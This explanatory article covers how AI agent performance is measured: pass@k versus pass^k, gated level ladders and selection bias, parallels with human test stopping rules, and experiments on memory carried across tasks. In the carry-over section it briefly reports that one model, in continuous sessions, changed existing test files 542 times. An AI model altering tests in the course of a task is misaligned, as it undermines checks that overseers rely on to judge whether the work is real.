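For the same agent and the same results, a 50% threshold puts the ceiling at level 4 by mean success, level 5 by pass@4 and level 2 by pass^4. The fitted curve puts these ceilings at 4.3, 6.0 and 2.6. The 6.0 is an extrapolation, because it is beyond the top of the ladder.

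The most useful measure depends on how the agent's work will be used. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run four attempts through reliable tests and keep one that works, but it can be misleading if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. Pass^k suits a company whose agent handles customers' refunds, where a single wrong payment may be costly.

With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator also has to estimate these probabilities without knowing p. If c of n runs pass, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the standard estimates are

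pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is estimated as the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k as the share that contain only successes. With three successes in six runs and k = 2, the estimates are 0.80 and 0.20. Putting the observed success rate, p = 3/6, into the formulas 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k would give 0.75 and 0.25 instead. On average, that shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

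The three measures differ less when an evaluator averages over many tasks and the agent is consistent on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run on the mixed tasks, its pass@4 across the whole group would be about 65% and its pass^4 about 35%. With a 50% chance on every task, the figures would be 94% and 6%.

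For an agent like this, a 50% horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks it can do and tasks of similar length that it cannot, so retrying a failed task is unlikely to help. The horizon alone does not show which tasks the agent will fail.

### What repeated failure can exclude

The bound of roughly 3/128 mentioned earlier, for a task with no success in 128 samples, comes from a short calculation. If the agent passes with probability p, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

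p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is too generous for very small n, as the table shows.

| Runs, all failed | 1 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact upper bound on the pass rate | 95% | 39% | 14% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3/n | – | 50% | 15% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Six failures are thus compatible with a pass rate of 39%, and an agent with that rate would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. An evaluator needs 29 failures in a row to rule out a pass rate of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that passes all six runs may have a true pass rate as low as 61%, which is one reason ceilings at very high reliability take so many runs to measure.

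*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to fill gaps in a timetable or similar plan so that the whole plan obeys a set of rules. The benchmark varies the number of gaps from 1 to 21, which makes the task longer. It also varies the number of decoys, which are options that look acceptable on their own but break a rule for the plan as a whole. Because there are two settings, an agent's ceiling is a boundary on a grid rather than a single point. The six gap settings and nine decoy settings make 54 combinations, and each appears once in each of six subject areas, such as meal planning, so each cell of the grid rests on six tasks. Even if an agent fails all six, its average success on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 39%, so the exact position of the boundary is uncertain. The broad pattern is much better supported, because neighbouring cells show the same decline.

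When the failures come from different tasks, the bound applies to the average pass rate across them. An agent that fails 100 tasks once each probably has an average pass rate below 3% on such tasks, but it may be good at one of them and have failed it by chance. The bound also holds only for the harness and budget used in those attempts.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size. They tested each size separately and read the ceiling from the success curve. Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the models had hit output length limits and that some puzzles had no solution.

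The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable was correct for the larger river crossings, but it does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks.

The objection about output length is harder to judge because it depends on how much a model has to write. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) describes the critics' calculation, which assumes about five tokens (short pieces of text) per move. If the model has to repeat the full sequence of moves at every step, the total is about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens for *n* disks. Seven disks would then need around 81,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. If the model writes each move only once, up to 13 disks fit within that limit.

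Su and colleagues then ran the puzzle themselves with up to eight disks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 along with their reasoning counterparts. They allowed 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. Success still collapsed as the number of disks grew, although the reasoning models collapsed at higher disk counts. Output limits therefore cannot explain the collapse in these runs, but they could affect larger puzzles.

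Another possible explanation was that the models lost track of where the disks were. To test this, Su and colleagues connected the two ordinary models to a simulated puzzle. The models made one move at a time and could see their full history, while the software blocked illegal moves and returned each new position. This should have helped if keeping track of the disks was the main problem, but success collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models often went in loops. With eight disks, they repeated a continuation they had already tried from the same position about 40% of the time.

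Su and colleagues suggest that the models may do better when writing a complete solution because they have memorised similar ones from their training data. Their evidence for a ceiling is limited because they tested one puzzle and ran each setting only once. A single failure excludes only a pass rate above 95%. Failures across several sizes and both models are stronger evidence, but they cannot show exactly where success drops below 50%.

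The steep drop in success also does not, by itself, distinguish a failure of reasoning from an accumulation of small errors. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake. It would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Plotted against the number of disks, these results look like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally reliable on every move. The loops that Su and colleagues observed show that their models' mistakes were not random slips of this kind.

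These experiments tested models from 2025, and puzzle results have improved greatly since. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance on tasks that require several consecutive reasoning steps, including all the puzzle tasks in its suite, even though the model could not write out its steps. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent also acts move by move and sees the result, the same model came close to a perfect score under one harness. These results come from different puzzles than Apple's, so they do not show how many disks GPT-6 Astra could handle, but they make it implausible that the 2025 collapse marked a general limit on language models' ability to solve puzzles with many steps.

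### Practice that fresh sessions leave out

Because a success curve describes an agent that starts each task afresh, it can make a level look much harder than it would be after practice. In the earlier example, an agent passes a level with two unfamiliar rules 32% of the time in a fresh session and 90% of the time once it has learned both rules on easier levels. On the curve fitted to the running example, 32% corresponds to a difficulty of about 5.0 and 90% to about 2.1. Independent evaluation would place this level well above the agent's 50% ceiling, although the agent could pass it reliably after practice.

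Running a thousand fresh sessions would measure the 32% more precisely but would not reveal the 90%. Pass@k has the same limitation, because the agent begins each of its k attempts without notes from the others. To find out whether an agent failed for lack of practice or lack of ability, an evaluator has to change what the agent carries into the task.

METR's time horizon has this limit by design. The tasks are self-contained, and METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor with little background on the project. It acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. An agent can still learn during a task. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. But the agent loses what it has learned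 when the task ends.

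## Stopping at the first failure and what that hides

When a run ends at the first failure, an agent's score depends on which levels it fails as well as how many. An agent that would pass four of five levels scores zero if the one it fails comes first, and four if it comes last. The effect on the average score is simple to calculate if the agent learns nothing from one level to the next, because its pass rate on each level is the same as in a fresh session.

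To clear level *k*, such an agent has to pass every level up to and including *k*. If its attempts are independent,

Pr(clear level *k*) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and the expected number of levels cleared is the sum of these products. For the running example:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected number cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level alone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.55 |
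| Gated | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.123 | 3.02 |
| Each level alone, one retry | >0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 4.30 |
| Gated, one retry per level | >0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 4.14 |

In gated runs, the agent clears the whole ladder 12.3% of the time and averages 3.02 levels, compared with 3.55 when the evaluator scores each level alone. The gate accounts for the entire difference of 0.53. One retry per level raises the gated figure to 4.14 and would raise the independent figure to 4.30. An evaluator who compared 4.14 with 3.55, the independent figure without retries, might wrongly conclude that the agent benefits from working through the ladder.

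The gate also lowers the agent's ceiling, meaning the highest level it clears at least half the time. When the agent attempts each level alone, its ceiling is level 4. In gated runs without retries, it clears level 4 only 41% of the time, so its ceiling is level 3. A single gated run is a poor guide to the ceiling because results vary so much between runs. The agent stops after clearing two levels or fewer in 32% of runs, after three in 27% and after four in 29%.

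### Levels the agent never reached

When an agent fails level 2 of a gated ladder, the evaluator records one failure and learns nothing about levels 3 to 5. Many scoring rules count those three levels as failures too. In the running example, the agent would have passed 1.7 of them on average.

An evaluator who records failed levels separately from untried ones can at least give a range for the agent's score. If an agent passes level 1 of a five-level ladder, fails level 2 and never attempts the rest, it would have passed between one and four levels had it attempted all five. Counting the untried levels as failures gives the lowest score in that range.

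Intelligence tests have the same problem, because examiners often stop after a run of errors and mark the unasked questions as wrong. In *Effects of Discontinue Rules on Psychometric Properties of Test Scores*, von Davier, Cho and Pan (2019) note that several earlier studies agree that this way of scoring biases estimates of ability the most. A small calculation shows that the bias is downward. For the agent that passed level 1 and failed level 2, fitting a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and the level numbers as difficulties gives a most likely ability of 1.5. Counting the three unseen levels as failures lowers it to about 1.1.

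If the evaluator runs the same ladder many times and the agent learns nothing, leaving out the levels a run never reached works well. Out of 1,000 gated runs of the running example, about 410 reach level 5 and 123 pass it, which gives the correct pass rate of 30%. The gate only reduces the number of results at the top levels. This method fails when the evaluator pools many different ladders, because the ladders on which the agent reaches level 5 are not typical.

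### How selection imitates learning

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 ladders. The agent passes each level with probability 0.9 on half of the ladders and 0.3 on the other half. The levels within a ladder are equally hard, and the agent learns nothing.

| Level | Easy ladders attempted | Hard ladders attempted | Passed | Pass rate among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
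| 2 | 900 | 300 | 900 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 810 | 90 | 756 | 0.84 |

The pass rate climbs from 0.60 to 0.84 only because the mix of ladders changes. Hard ladders make up half of the attempts at level 1 and a tenth at level 3. The rise could be mistaken for an agent improving with practice or a ladder getting easier. If the evaluator ran every level in a fresh session, the pass rate would be 0.60 throughout.

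Selection can even hide a real rise in difficulty. Suppose pass rates fall by five points at each level, from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.80 on the easy ladders and from 0.30 to 0.25 to 0.20 on the hard ones. The pass rate among survivors rises from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.75, while the rate in fresh sessions would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

Demographers know this effect well. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) discusses why released prisoners become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Individuals may be changing, but the rate would also fall if each person's risk stayed constant and some had a higher risk than others, because high-risk people would tend to reoffend sooner and drop out of the count. In one numerical example, 80% of a population has a constant risk of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest has a constant risk of 0.01. The overall rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards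 0.01.

The same ambiguity arises within a single long task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that an agent's chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given that it has not failed so far, probably falls as the task continues, though Ord had earlier suggested that it stays constant. Agents may become less likely to fail once they are past the opening stages of a task, but the same decline would appear across a set of tasks if each had its own constant risk.

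### Gated results on 120 ladders

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is large enough to show these effects in real results. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 ladders, which cover 89 job roles and have five levels each. To pass a level, an agent's submission must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at level 1 and 37 at level 5. A second agent grades the submissions. It agreed with human graders on 96.86% of individual items, but a single wrongly failed item fails the level and ends the ladder.

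The developers tested 17 configurations, each pairing one of four harnesses with one of eleven models. In the first trial, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed, but not the specific item or the answer, and could submit once more. Any levels it did not reach counted as failed.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, cleared 42.17% of the levels in the first trial. In the second, it cleared 47.67% and completed 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Feedback and a second submission raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The eleven models included GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may already understate what the strongest agents can do.

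The published pass rates also show how many of the counted failures were real. These are the figures for five configurations in the second trial:

| Model and harness | Passed | Failed | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 286 | 92 | 222 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 241 | 97 | 262 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 199 | 99 | 302 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, OpenClaw | 119 | 118 | 363 |
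| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 60 | 116 | 424 |

An agent can fail at most one level on a gated ladder, so no configuration could fail more than 120 levels. The best and worst agents in the table fail nearly the same number of levels. Their scores differ mainly because the worse agents fail earlier and leave more levels unattempted.

Opus 5 never attempted 222 of the 314 levels counted as failures. Its true score on the 600 levels could therefore be anywhere from 47.67%, if it would have failed all 222, to 84.7%, if it would have passed them all. The true score is very likely nearer the bottom of this range, since the missing levels come from ladders on which the agent had already failed a level and most of them are meant to be harder, but how near can't be determined from the gated results. Dividing the passes by the levels attempted gives 75.7%, which is probably too high for the same reason.

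#### Early stops

Most ladders ended early. In the first trial, every configuration cleared at most one level on more than half of its ladders. The count of these ladders ranged from 61 for Opus 5 to 115 for GLM 5.3 in the OpenClaw harness, with a median of 87. In the second trial, the median fell to 80, and only Opus 5, with 52, was below half.

An agent's pass rate on level 1 limits how far it can get, but only loosely predicts how many ladders it completes. Across the 17 configurations in the second trial, the level 1 pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of all levels cleared and 0.42 with the share of ladders completed. Qwen3.8-Max passed level 1 on 74% of ladders with one harness and 65% with another, both above the median, but completed only 2.5% and 1.7% of the ladders, both well below the median.

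#### Feedback and second attempts

A gate makes the gain from a second submission hard to interpret, because an agent that passes one more level also gets to attempt the next. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, the most of any configuration, both because it attempted more levels in the second trial (338, up from 274) and because it passed a larger share of them (71%, up from 59%).

The two trials were also separate runs of the whole exam, so chance affects the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw scored 1.3 points lower when it was allowed a second submission. The extra attempt could not have lowered its score directly, though the agent might have kept unhelpful lessons from the feedback.

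The comparison does not separate the value of the feedback from the value of trying again. *LEAF* (2026), an experiment with agents that control robots, has a design that could help separate them. For each model, it takes a fixed set of failed first attempts and gives fresh agents one retry with one of four amounts of information, the smallest being only that the attempt failed. The evidence is limited, with 14 to 18 failed attempts per model, but it suggests that agents' main difficulty was working out why the first attempt had failed. Agents told the physical cause devised their own recovery and adjusted as they went, while those given a prescribed repair tended to follow it mechanically.

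In the exam, second submissions helped much less than they would in the running example. The median configuration passed level 1 on 55% of ladders in the first trial. If every ladder were equally hard for it and the second submission were an independent attempt, it would pass about 80% with two. The median in the second trial was 62.5%, even with feedback. This is probably because ladders differ greatly in how hard they are for a given agent, so an agent that fails once will usually fail again. When ladders differ in this way, selection also raises the pass rate among survivors.

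#### Pass rates among survivors

That rate did rise. In the first trial, the median configuration passed level 2 on 50% of the ladders where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 75% of those where it had passed level 4. In the second trial, the figures were 55% and 80%. The developers warn against taking this to mean that later assignments are easier. Each rate covers only the ladders on which the agent had passed every earlier level, and the agent also carries forward its experience from those levels. The rates combine the effects of selection and experience, and gated runs alone cannot separate them.

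The pass rates at later levels are also based on very few ladders. In the second trial, the median configuration had 75 ladders left at level 2 but only 14 at level 5, where seven configurations had fewer than ten. Qwen3.8-Max in OpenClaw passed level 4 on just 2 of the 13 ladders that reached it, then passed level 5 on both. Its 100% pass rate at level 5 is compatible with a true rate as low as 22%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound after repeated failures.

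### The case for gates

Gates save money, especially with weak agents, which would otherwise spend most of the budget failing hard tasks. Opus 5's second trial cost $720.56 for 378 attempted levels, or about $1.91 each. At that price, the 222 levels it never reached would have added about $420, and probably more because later levels are longer.

A gate is also realistic when later work needs earlier work. In one ladder of the *Continual Learning Exam*, the agent maintains a processor design for a team that makes chips. It first lists which bug fixes in a newer version affect the team's chip, then measures an error that one of those fixes addresses. Next it adapts the fixes to the older design, shows that the patched design is secure, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. If the list from level 1 is wrong, the agent may fail several later levels because of that one mistake,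 and the gate prevents the evaluator from counting it several times. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the tasks refer to files from earlier levels.

If a company wants to hand such a project to an agent and leave it alone, the most relevant number is the chance of completing the whole ladder, so the running example's 12.3% is more informative than its average of 3.55 levels. But if a colleague would normally check the list, correct it and let the work continue, the gate is stricter than the job requires.

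The exam's software lets an evaluator start an agent at any level, with the necessary files from earlier levels already prepared. Starting all 120 ladders at level 3 would give a pass rate for that level that includes ladders where the agent would have failed level 1 or 2. However, *Continual Learning Exam* reports only runs that start at level 1. Besides removing the requirement to pass earlier levels, starting partway up would give the agent correct files in place of its own, without the experience of producing them.

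Evaluators could keep most of the savings from stopping early by letting a random tenth of the failed ladders continue from prepared files. Because the sample is random, its results would represent the rest. For Opus 5, this would mean running about 22 more levels.

The scoring also affects how much an early stop matters. ARC-AGI-3, for example, gives later levels more weight, so an agent that stops early loses a larger share of the score than the share of levels it misses.

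### Why human tests stop early

Examiners have stopped tests early since the first intelligence test, in which Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon asked harder and harder questions until the child reached a ceiling. Chen and colleagues explain that a full Wechsler battery can take a child two hours, and that a long run of questions beyond the child's ability causes frustration, fatigue and random guessing. Stopping early can therefore save time and make the score more accurate. An AI agent does not get discouraged, so only the time saved is clearly a reason to stop its test early.

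Many tests also skip the easy questions. Under a basal rule, the examiner starts at a question suited to the child's age and, if the child can't answer a few in a row, works backwards to easier questions until the child can. The child gets credit for everything below that point. Similarly, the discontinue rule gives no credit for anything above the point where the test stops. A glossary from the publisher McGraw Hill describes the result as a "presumed" ceiling and contrasts it with testing the limits, in which the examiner continues past the normal stopping point to see what else the person can do.

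Human tests rarely stop at the first error. If the agent in the running example stopped only after two failures in a row, it would pass 3.50 levels on average, almost the same as the 3.55 it passes when it attempts every level. The rule saves little testing on such a short ladder, since the agent still attempts 4.9 levels on average. Stopping at the first failure reduces this to 3.9 but lowers the score by half a level.

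The trade-off matters more on longer tests. Chen and colleagues studied a vocabulary test of 144 questions in 12 blocks, given to 209 six-year-olds. The examiner normally stops after a block with at least eight errors. The researchers used the recorded answers to calculate what each child would have scored under stricter rules. Lowering the threshold to seven errors would have cut the median test from 108 questions to 84 and left 60% of the scores unchanged, but one child would have lost 30 points and fallen 58 percentile ranks. A threshold of four errors would have lowered the median child's score by 15 points.

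An evaluator of agents can use the same method by running every level once without a gate, applying several stopping rules to the recorded results, and seeing how much each rule changes the score. This works only if the levels do not depend on one another and the agent carries nothing between them. Otherwise, the gate would have changed the results on later levels.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a stopping rule becomes too strict when the questions are in the wrong order for the group taking the test. This would apply to the agents in *GameWorld*, which made more progress on its fourth level than on its first.

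### Staircases and adaptive tests

In hearing research, a ladder that ends at the first failure is an old procedure called the method of limits. The experimenter plays a clearly audible tone and makes it quieter step by step until the listener misses it, then averages the last two levels to estimate the level at which the listener hears the tone half the time. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, objects that most of the trials are far from that level and that the estimate can be substantially biased, depending on the step size and starting level.

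Both problems affect agent ladders. Suppose an evaluator adds nine levels at the bottom of the running example, each as easy as level 1. The agent's chance of passing all the easy levels falls from 95% to 60%, because it could fail at any of them. Its stopping level, counted from the old level 1, would drop even though its ability had not changed.

A staircase avoids this by continuing after a failure. The experimenter makes the task harder after each success and easier after each failure, so the level moves up and down around the point where the success rate is 50%. Levitt recommends continuing until the direction has changed at least six or eight times, then averaging the peaks and valleys. Changing the rule changes the success rate at which the level settles. If the task becomes harder only after two successes in a row and easier after any failure, the level settles where the success rate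 p satisfies p² = 0.5, or p = 0.707. On the curve fitted to the running example, the simple staircase would settle around 4.3 and this one around 3.4.

Computerised adaptive testing takes the idea further. After every answer, the program updates its estimate of the person's ability and chooses the question that will tell it most, usually one the person has about an even chance of answering. It stops when the uncertainty is small enough. In the logistic model, the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

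1 / √(Σ a²p(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the questions asked. With a slope of 1, reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 questions at a success rate of 50% but 85 questions at 95%. A gated ladder spends many of its attempts on levels of the second kind.

### When the agent learns during the test

Levitt lists four assumptions behind conventional procedures: success changes steadily in one direction with difficulty, the success curve does not move during the test, the curve has a known shape, and each response is independent of the others and of what came before. An agent that learns during the test violates the second and fourth assumptions. On a ladder whose later levels combine earlier lessons, the first can also fail, because an agent may find level 4 easier after level 3 than it found level 3.

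A staircase strictly needs only the first assumption. If ability changes gradually, the levels tested change with it, and their successive averages show the drift. But the evaluator needs several different tasks at each level, because if an agent returns to the same task with its notes, its second result also reflects what it remembers about that task.

An adaptive test is less suited to an agent that improves during the session, because its usual model assumes a single ability throughout. If the agent improves halfway through, the test may produce an estimate with a small standard error that doesn't match the agent's ability either before or after the improvement. The difficulty ratings can also be wrong if the developers measured them on agents without earlier practice. Finally, an adaptive test or a basal rule skips the easy levels, which removes practice that would have made the later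 ones easier.

Experimenters see something similar with people. In a mailing list post, *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, Protopapas writes that staircases seemed best for training inexperienced listeners in what to listen for. Tests at fixed levels kept such listeners from learning and gave higher, less reliable thresholds. This is one researcher's experience, but it shows that the procedure can change the ability it is meant to measure.

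In a gated run, learning from earlier levels raises the score, while stopping at the first failure lowers it. Suppose that experience from earlier levels removes a third of the failures on levels 2 to 5 of the running example, so that the pass rate on level 5 rises from 0.30 to 0.53. The agent then clears 3.47 levels on average in a gated run, which is still fewer than the 3.55 it would pass in fresh sessions, even though it has improved at every level after the first. If experience removes half of the failures, the gated average rises to 3.74, above the 3.55 for fresh sessions.

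A gated score lower than the independent score is therefore not evidence that the agent failed to learn. To detect learning, the evaluator has to compare pass rates on the same level with and without experience of the earlier levels, and include the ladders that gating would have cut short.

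## Carrying memory and files from one task to the next

Comparing an agent's results with and without experience from earlier tasks can show whether that experience helped or hurt its performance.

### What persists and what it does

The most direct way to carry memory forward is to keep the conversation, so that the model sees its earlier instructions, actions and results while it works on the new task. The amount of text a model can take in at once is limited by its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Other harnesses keep the agent's own notes, or store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that look relevant. Some also keep the model's reasoning, which matters a lot in ARC-AGI-3.

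Files can outlast the conversation, so an agent may find a script on disk after compaction has removed the discussion of the script's limits. The environment can persist too, so a calendar entry the agent deleted by mistake in one task is still missing in the next.

Carrying over memory and files can help, since an agent that has fixed ten bugs in a codebase can reuse what it learned about where things are. But old material can also distract the model or be out of date, and one wrong note or faulty script can cause errors in several later tasks.

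Persistent errors are hard to avoid when nobody corrects the agent's memory. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated personal assistants through 25 sessions each, carrying over the memory and the state of the applications as the agent had left them. Failures involving the link between facts about the user and the right way to carry out a task rose from 59.8% of failures in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones. The mix of failures changed, but these percentages don't show whether failures became more common.

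### The sequential gap

Froger and colleagues measure the overall effect of carry-over with the sequential gap:

sequential gap = success rate in a continuous session − success rate on the same tasks run independently

A negative gap means that the agent does worse when it keeps its earlier work. Because the gap is an average, it can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose the agent in the running example works through the ladder in one session without a gate, with these invented results:

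| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Continuous session | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Gap in points | 0 | +5 | +10 | −15 | 0 | 0 |

The average gap is zero, but the agent's ceiling at 50% success has fallen from level 4 to level 3.

### The same tasks with and without resets

Froger and colleagues at Meta published experiments in November 2026 that come close to isolating carry-over. Their programming tasks are 420 problems from 11 codebases in SWE-Bench Pro. Each session covers up to 40 problems from one codebase, in the order of the software's history. The 255 assistant tasks come from the GAIA2 benchmark and take place on a simulated smartphone. The agent searches for information in 160 of them and carries out actions in the other 95. The assistant tasks are grouped into 20 sequences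 of 4 to 20 tasks each.

On GAIA2, the researchers ordered the tasks so that completing one as intended never makes a later one impossible. They dropped 65 action tasks that did not fit any such order. The agents' mistakes still carried over to later tasks.

Both conditions used the same tasks and graders, a failure did not end the session, and the tasks were not in order of difficulty, so neither early stopping nor rising difficulty can explain the gap. But every repeat used the same order, so the experiment does not show whether shuffling the tasks would change the result.

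The table gives the average success rates in percent, first in fresh sessions and then in continuous ones.

| Model | Assistant: search | Assistant: actions | Programming | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 | −5.9 |

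Scores in fresh sessions did little to predict these differences. On the programming tasks, the three models were within 3.4 points of one another in fresh sessions, and only DeepSeek v4 Pro fell clearly behind in continuous ones. Its losses exceed the 95% margin of error on search and programming but not on the action tasks. None of the other two models' gaps is distinguishable from zero, though the margin for Opus 4.6 on the action tasks is wide enough to allow a loss of about 8 points.

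A loss of this size matters more on a gated ladder. If carry-over lowered the running example's pass rates by 6 points on levels 2 to 5, the average across all five levels would fall from 0.71 to 0.66. The chance of clearing the whole ladder would fall from 12.3% to 7.7%, assuming the results on different levels are independent.

#### Less consistent results

The share of tasks solved in every run, or pass^k, was lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones for eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, even where the average barely changed. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. It solved 60.2% at least once in both conditions, so the share it solved in some runs but not others rose from 15.7% to 23.3%.

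This is what we would expect if success depends partly on what the agent happened to leave behind earlier in the run. The share of tasks solved at least once changed by no more than 2.6 points for any model, so carry-over rarely put a task entirely out of reach, though it made success less dependable.

#### Less effort, and scripts with hidden limits

All three models did less work per task in continuous sessions. Their output fell by 20% to 60%, as measured in tokens. On the assistant tasks the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was close to full. (Total computing costs need not fall as much, because the model has to process a longer history at each step.)

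Producing less output was often harmless. On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cut its output from about 14,600 tokens per task to 7,900 and lost less than a point of accuracy, apparently because it did not have to explore a familiar codebase again. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output by 60%, but it committed early to broad, poorly aimed edits and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

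On the assistant tasks, the agents began writing scripts, unprompted, to process the phone's data, and they reused these scripts later. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so any later task that needed the 131st contact would go wrong. Across 1,574 runs in continuous sessions, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when their script stopped at a fixed limit and 86.7% when it checked that it had retrieved everything. This comparison pools all models and tasks without adjustment, so some of the difference may arise because weaker models wrote more of the scripts with fixed limits, or because those scripts were more common in harder tasks.

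#### A larger window made things worse

Details lost in summaries were not the main problem. When Froger and colleagues raised the context window on the programming tasks from 200,000 tokens to a million, enough to keep nearly the whole history of a session, every model did worse. Compared with fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 now scored 4.3 points lower, Opus 4.6 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro 15.1 points lower. A long unedited history therefore seems to do harm of its own.

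They also reduced the context window on the assistant tasks to 32,000 tokens, which forced frequent summaries even in fresh sessions. On the search tasks, Opus 4.6 then scored 5.6 points higher in continuous sessions than in fresh ones. Most of the change in this gap came from its score in fresh sessions, which fell from 87.6% to 82.8%. The same model can therefore score lower or higher in continuous sessions than in fresh ones on the same tasks, depending only on the window size set in the harness.

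The experiments do not separate the possible causes of a failure, such as a damaged environment, a poor summary, an outdated belief or too little effort. These causes can all occur in the same session and affect one another.

#### Training without resets

Froger and colleagues then tested whether training could reduce the gap. They trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on 9,600 assistant tasks similar to those in GAIA2. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. In the full method, called Seq-RL, each training run started from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including earlier failures, and continued through six more tasks without a reset. Other versions left out the saved history, the sequence of six tasks, or both.

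None of the training involved programming, but it had a large effect on the programming tasks:

| Training | Fresh sessions | Continuous sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks in fresh sessions | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, no saved history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Single tasks after a saved history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row after a saved history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

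Most of the improvement came from practice with a long history. Adding the six-task sequences raised accuracy only a little, but it cut the model's output by 21% to 41% across the three sets of tasks. After training with the full method, the model also spent more turns running tests in continuous sessions, 2.7 per programming task compared with 1.1 before.

Success rose by about two percentage points in fresh sessions and by more than 16 in continuous sessions. Getting better at solving single programming problems therefore accounts for only a small part of what the model learned. This is the best evidence so far that handling accumulated experience is partly a separate skill, although it comes from one model.

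### Sequences built to reward learning

Unlike the tasks in these experiments, those in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) are meant to teach the agent something. Each sequence has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working through the tasks. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

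Their measure of learning, which they call gain, is the same subtraction as the sequential gap. To compare different kinds of task, they divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (continuous − fresh) / (maximum − fresh)

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves, so a rise from 40% to 55% and a rise from 80% to 85% are both gains of 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history, reached 25.4% across six subject areas. In three of them, including poker and work on a codebase, it hardly improved with experience. Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers were incorrect.

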